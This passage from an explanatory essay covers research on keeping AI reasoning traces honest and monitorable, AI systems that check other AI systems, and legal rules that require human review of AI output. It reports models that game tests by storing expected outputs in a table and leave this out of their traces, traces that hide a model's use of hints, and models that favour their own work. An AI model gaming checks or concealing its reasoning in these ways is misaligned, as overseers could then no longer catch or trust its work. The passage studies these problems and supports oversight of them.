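*I(question; answer | trace) ≈ 0*

To measure the first, they ask how well a separate model can predict the answer from the trace. For the other two, they calculate how strongly the answer would react to a tiny change in each token, then compare the tokens of the question with those of the trace:

*shortcut share = sensitivity to the question / sensitivity to all the text*

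A high share suggests that the model answers directly from the question. These measures don't require a planted hint, so in principle they work on any task. The researchers tested them by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One model reported using the hint in 89.4% of its traces and the other in 54.3%, and these measures ranked the two correctly. But with only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time, and another of the researchers' measures got the order wrong.

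They also tested four changes to training, all of which keep the reward the same and change only how the model learns from it. In the most successful one, only the tokens of the trace directly shape the update, so the model learns mainly by improving what it writes in the trace. Another prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while the software calculates the update.

In one experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. All the models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the program. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the table in their traces and described a normal search for bugs. After training with three of the four new methods, the table usually appeared in the trace. The models still cheated, but someone who read the trace could catch them.

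In the most demanding test, Jia and colleagues trained a model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. With their best method, the model solved as many problems without hints as an ordinarily trained model and followed wrong hints about as often. When it gave the hinted answer, its trace revealed the hint about 90% of the time, whereas the ordinarily trained model's traces revealed the hint less and less as training went on.

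That 90% may overstate how often the model admitted using the hint, because it appears to count any trace that contains the hinted number. The model gave that number as its answer, so it could appear in a trace even if the model never admitted where it came from. A stricter count of explicit admissions is better evidence, and it stayed stable under the new method but fell under ordinary training. The largest model the researchers trained with the new methods had 12 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading models.

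### Why developers try not to polish traces

Leading developers have mostly agreed not to reward models for writing nice-looking traces, though this would be a simpler way to make traces readable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, recommends in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, other things being equal, companies avoid training traces to "look nice". Like Korbak and colleagues, the Forum wants to keep traces useful to monitors, which is also why it doesn't recommend publishing them.

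Some invented numbers show what polishing would cost. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time, and its traces are messy in 60% of those cases but in only 20% of the cases where it is right. Then

*P(wrong | messy trace) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 43%*

and the same calculation for a tidy trace gives about 11%. A reader could check the messy ones first. If the developer trains the model until every trace is tidy, the answers are still wrong 20% of the time, but the reader can no longer tell where to look. The traces would be more pleasant to read and carry less information. The same applies to content. A model that loses reward whenever its trace mentions cheating can respond by leaving out the mention and continuing to cheat.

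The norm has drawbacks, and companies don't follow it strictly. DeepSeek, for example, mildly polished its model's traces by rewarding the model for keeping to one language. Rewarding individual steps also trains the trace, and the Forum accepts that this may be the right choice even if it makes the trace less informative to monitors. Jia and colleagues avoid most of this conflict because they never reward a trace for how it looks.

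Kim and Lee's division of labour also fits the norm, since a company could leave the trace alone and train a model to write a separate text for the reader. But training the model on users' approval of that text would bring back the problem Wen and colleagues studied. A verifier trained against deceptive solutions seems a better judge than users, at least on problems with known answers.

### AI systems as checkers

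The small verifier is one example of an AI that checks another AI's work. Such checkers can process thousands of long answers, and they sometimes find errors that experts miss, as when an AI tool found the false claim that Buzzard had read past. They don't always need special training. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which general language models, asked to criticise a solution step by step, did better than step-scoring models, which performed poorly on harder mathematics.

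The main weakness of using one model to check another is that models often make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the checking model misses one wrong answer in ten. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, about one wrong answer gets through. If it shares half of the first model's mistakes, it accepts those five and misses about one in ten of the rest, so five or six get through. A "checked by a second AI" label would be equally reassuring in both cases.

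Kirchner and colleagues found signs of this in their game. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool and the prover's solutions stayed hard to read. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result.

A wrong argument can also mislead the checker. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises that came with a misleading suggestion from the user. When the suggestion included a plausible wrong justification written by another model, performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of misleading suggestion. Some of the strongest models were among the most easily misled. The models were solving exercises rather than grading them, but a checker that reads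 a wrong solution first is in much the same position. Having the checker solve the problem before it sees the solution would probably be safer.

Models also seem biased in favour of their own work. The research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A manager who asks a model to choose between its own draft and an employee's may therefore end up with the worse one. The same bias could reinforce itself in training, because a model that grades its own answers would reward its existing habits. Hiding who wrote each draft may not help if the model favours its own style, so a developer would need people who can recognise better work to grade at least a sample.

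## Rules that require a human check

Some laws and professional rules make somebody responsible for checking an AI's work, or require companies to build systems that people can check. Such rules now cover high-risk AI in the European Union, some medical software in the United States, and the documents that lawyers file in court.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended for certain uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act sets separate duties for the provider that develops the system and the deployer, such as a bank, that uses it.

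Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could lower it, and, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output. Article 13 does not require a reasoning trace or mention whether an explanation is faithful.

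The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. In the hiring experiment, the researchers told participants exactly which rating the AI lacked, and its reasoning still made them agree with it more. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but the deployer decides whether an employee has ten minutes or 30 seconds for each case. Another article requires deployers to appoint competent people and support them, but sets no minimum time per case.

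The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. A provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply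 with the law.

Whether Article 14 achieves anything could depend on those standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but it can't show whether the staff improve the decisions.

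Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. An official overrules 20 of the wrong decisions, but also 30 of the 950 right ones. There are now 60 wrong decisions instead of 50, even though the official had the training, authority and technical means to overrule the AI. Discovering this requires knowing the right answers. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures and counting how many the screeners spot. A deployer could similarly plant wrong recommendations among real cases, as long as nobody acted on them.

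### The FDA's test for medical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Congress has excluded software that advises health professionals from this regulation if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision rather than replace it. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

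If a product meets all four, the company can sell it without the evidence that the FDA may demand for a device. The doctor's check replaces the regulator's, so if doctors don't do it, the product may go unchecked.

The FDA recommends that companies describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method and underlying data, along with the results of any validation studies. The software should also show how its advice relates to the particular patient. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure based on published guidelines. It shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and any information missing from the record.

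Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the FDA considers a doctor unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking. But a busy doctor may also lack time to review an ordinary recommendation, and the agency classifies products by their intended use, not by how busy their users are. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

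European law on medical devices has a similar weakness. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law classifies an AI product as informing or driving a decision based on its intended purpose, even though its actual influence depends on how clinicians behave.

The latest American guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a company now need only summarize its approach in enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice.

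### Would a reasoning trace pass?

A trace alone would probably fall short of the FDA's recommendations. It might show how the model applied medical knowledge to the patient, but not how the developer tested the model or which patients the data covered. A company could supply that information separately and present the trace as the rest of the "basis". The guidance isn't binding and allows other approaches, so such a product might well comply formally.

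Xu (2026) argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* that language models fail the test if one takes it seriously. The basis of a recommendation is a calculation of token probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and the model's explanation is just more output. Its citations may be invented, or real but irrelevant, and a single confident recommendation hides the model's uncertainty.

Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. The patient needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The prescribing information calls for 2.5 mg twice a day instead of 5 mg if at least two of these conditions hold:

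*age ≥ 80, weight ≤ 60 kg, creatinine ≥ 1.5 mg/dL*

All three conditions hold, but the model still recommends 5 mg and cites nonexistent guideline text to claim that they don't. A busy doctor finds the argument convincing and approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

The example supports Xu's point about citations better than the point about token probabilities. The doctor needed to see the three conditions from the real prescribing information beside the patient's three values, which she could have compared in seconds. She did not need to know how the model reached 5 mg. The FDA's examples also treat the basis as the medical grounds for the advice, such as guidelines and studies, rather than the cause of the program's output. On that reading, a faithful trace is not enough to qualify and may not be required.

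Showing the model's reasoning trace should therefore not be enough to pass the test. The FDA wants companies to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, which is hard to do with thousands of words of reasoning. A better product would use the model to find the relevant rule, then show that rule with its source and the patient's values.

Even this would leave some errors hard to catch. A doctor can confirm the apixaban dose from such a display and still not notice that the model overlooked another drug the patient takes. Most of the online workers who read flawed explanations missed an omitted step. Doctors should do better, but the FDA suggests only that companies "may need" to test their product with users in some cases.

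### Lawyers and the courts

The duty on lawyers is much simpler. In *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had put false material before a court after the actual or suspected use of AI. It held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research.

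Frederick Ayinde was seeking temporary housing from a London council. His barrister cited a High Court ruling, *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The reference number given for it belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. In the same document, the barrister wrote that a council must provide housing while it reviews its decision, although the word in the statute is "may". The second mistake is harder to find, because the statute is real and the barrister only misstated its effect.

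The judges listed possible sanctions, including public criticism, orders to pay costs and referral to a professional regulator. Deliberate deception can lead to prosecution. The judges said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough, and that in future cases courts would ask whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent such errors. The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges did not start contempt proceedings against the lawyers in either case. They did refer Ayinde's solicitor to his regulator, even though they had no reason to suspect that he had deliberately misled the court, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025).

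The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible. It requires "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" (quoted in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI*, 2024), and the degree depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if the tool was designed for legal work or has proved reliable. A commentary in the National Law Review objects that the opinion itself calls these tools a rapidly moving target, so a lawyer's experience with one may not apply to a version released a week later.

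The opinion is right that a reliable tool justifies less checking, since each check then prevents less harm. But lawyers need a way to know that the tool is reliable, and a lawyer who has stopped checking sees few of the errors that would change her mind. There is little reason to use the flexible rule for citations anyway, because looking up a case takes little effort compared with the damage it could prevent.

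It is unclear how much the threat of sanctions achieves, since Charlotin attributes most of the recent fall in new cases to better tools. The duty is at least easy to enforce, because a database search shows whether a citation exists, and each side has a lawyer with a strong interest in finding the other's mistakes. In Ayinde's case, the council's side raised the problem.

### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human check can do harm. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assumed that officials could recognise and overrule bad recommendations. But the research he reviewed showed that people often follow wrong advice and overrule correct advice, and that explanations of the advice do not reliably help.

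Green argues that such a policy fails and also makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because the agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person then takes the blame for errors she had no realistic way to catch, while the agency and the developer avoid it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending, although the company kept its method secret. Judges had to receive written warnings about the score and could not treat it as decisive. The ruling relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard but did not require evidence that they could tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one.

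Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and then that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could review this evidence before the agency was allowed to use the system.

The experiments on safeguards mostly support his claim about people's abilities, since even designs that made people think first only partly reduced overreliance. Practitioners have noticed the problem too. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one says that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

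But the claim is too general if it covers every kind of check. Much of the research on public algorithms concerns predictions, which nobody can verify when they are made, and Fok and Weld's review suggests that people do better when they can confirm an answer. A benefits officer may be unable to judge a fraud score but able to see that the system recorded the wrong income.

Defenders of oversight can also reply that a person does more than catch errors. She can listen to an applicant whose circumstances the system never recorded, and she can answer for the decision. These are good reasons to have an official if she has the time and authority to act on what she hears. But they don't show that the algorithm is safe, and Green objects to using oversight as evidence that it is.

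His claim that oversight rules encourage governments to adopt bad algorithms is harder to assess. Experiments on readers can't test it, because it concerns what agencies would have bought without the rule. The EU's experience might help, but only after the duties in Article 14 begin to apply.

### Requiring a person or requiring a result

A rule can require that a person be able to check, as Article 14 and the FDA's test mostly do, or it can require a result that others can verify. The High Court's duty is closer to the second kind. The judges could look for *El Gendi* themselves, so they did not need to know how long the barrister had spent on her research or how much she trusted her tools.

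The FDA is considering a move in this direction for medical products that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper outlining an approach that Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes as modelled on the training of physicians. A product would first take standardised tests, and then the developer would confirm its performance in clinical settings. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists some of the possible tests in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), including whether the product recognises an emergency, calculates doses correctly, admits uncertainty and gives the same advice when someone rewords the question. Products for patients might face stricter demands, because patients can't check the output.

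This would rely less on the doctor's reading of any one answer, but it has problems too. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA conceding that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. A model could also have seen the test questions during training. And a doctor can't tell from a good average whether today's recommendation is wrong, so she would still need a way to check it.

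The FDA's discussion paper may also change little for products that now escape review. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not explain which AI functions count as devices. The agency has since received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal guidance could be years away.

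Rules about results also require agreement on what a good result is. A court can insist that a cited case exists, and a regulator can insist on the right dose of apixaban. Whether a family deserves priority for housing is partly a question of values, and no test set can settle it. A rule that requires a human check still makes sense for such decisions, but regulators could ask for evidence of how well the person does the parts of the work that have right answers. For example, an agency that employs officials to catch an algorithm's factual errors could insert some errors deliberately and publish how many the officials find.
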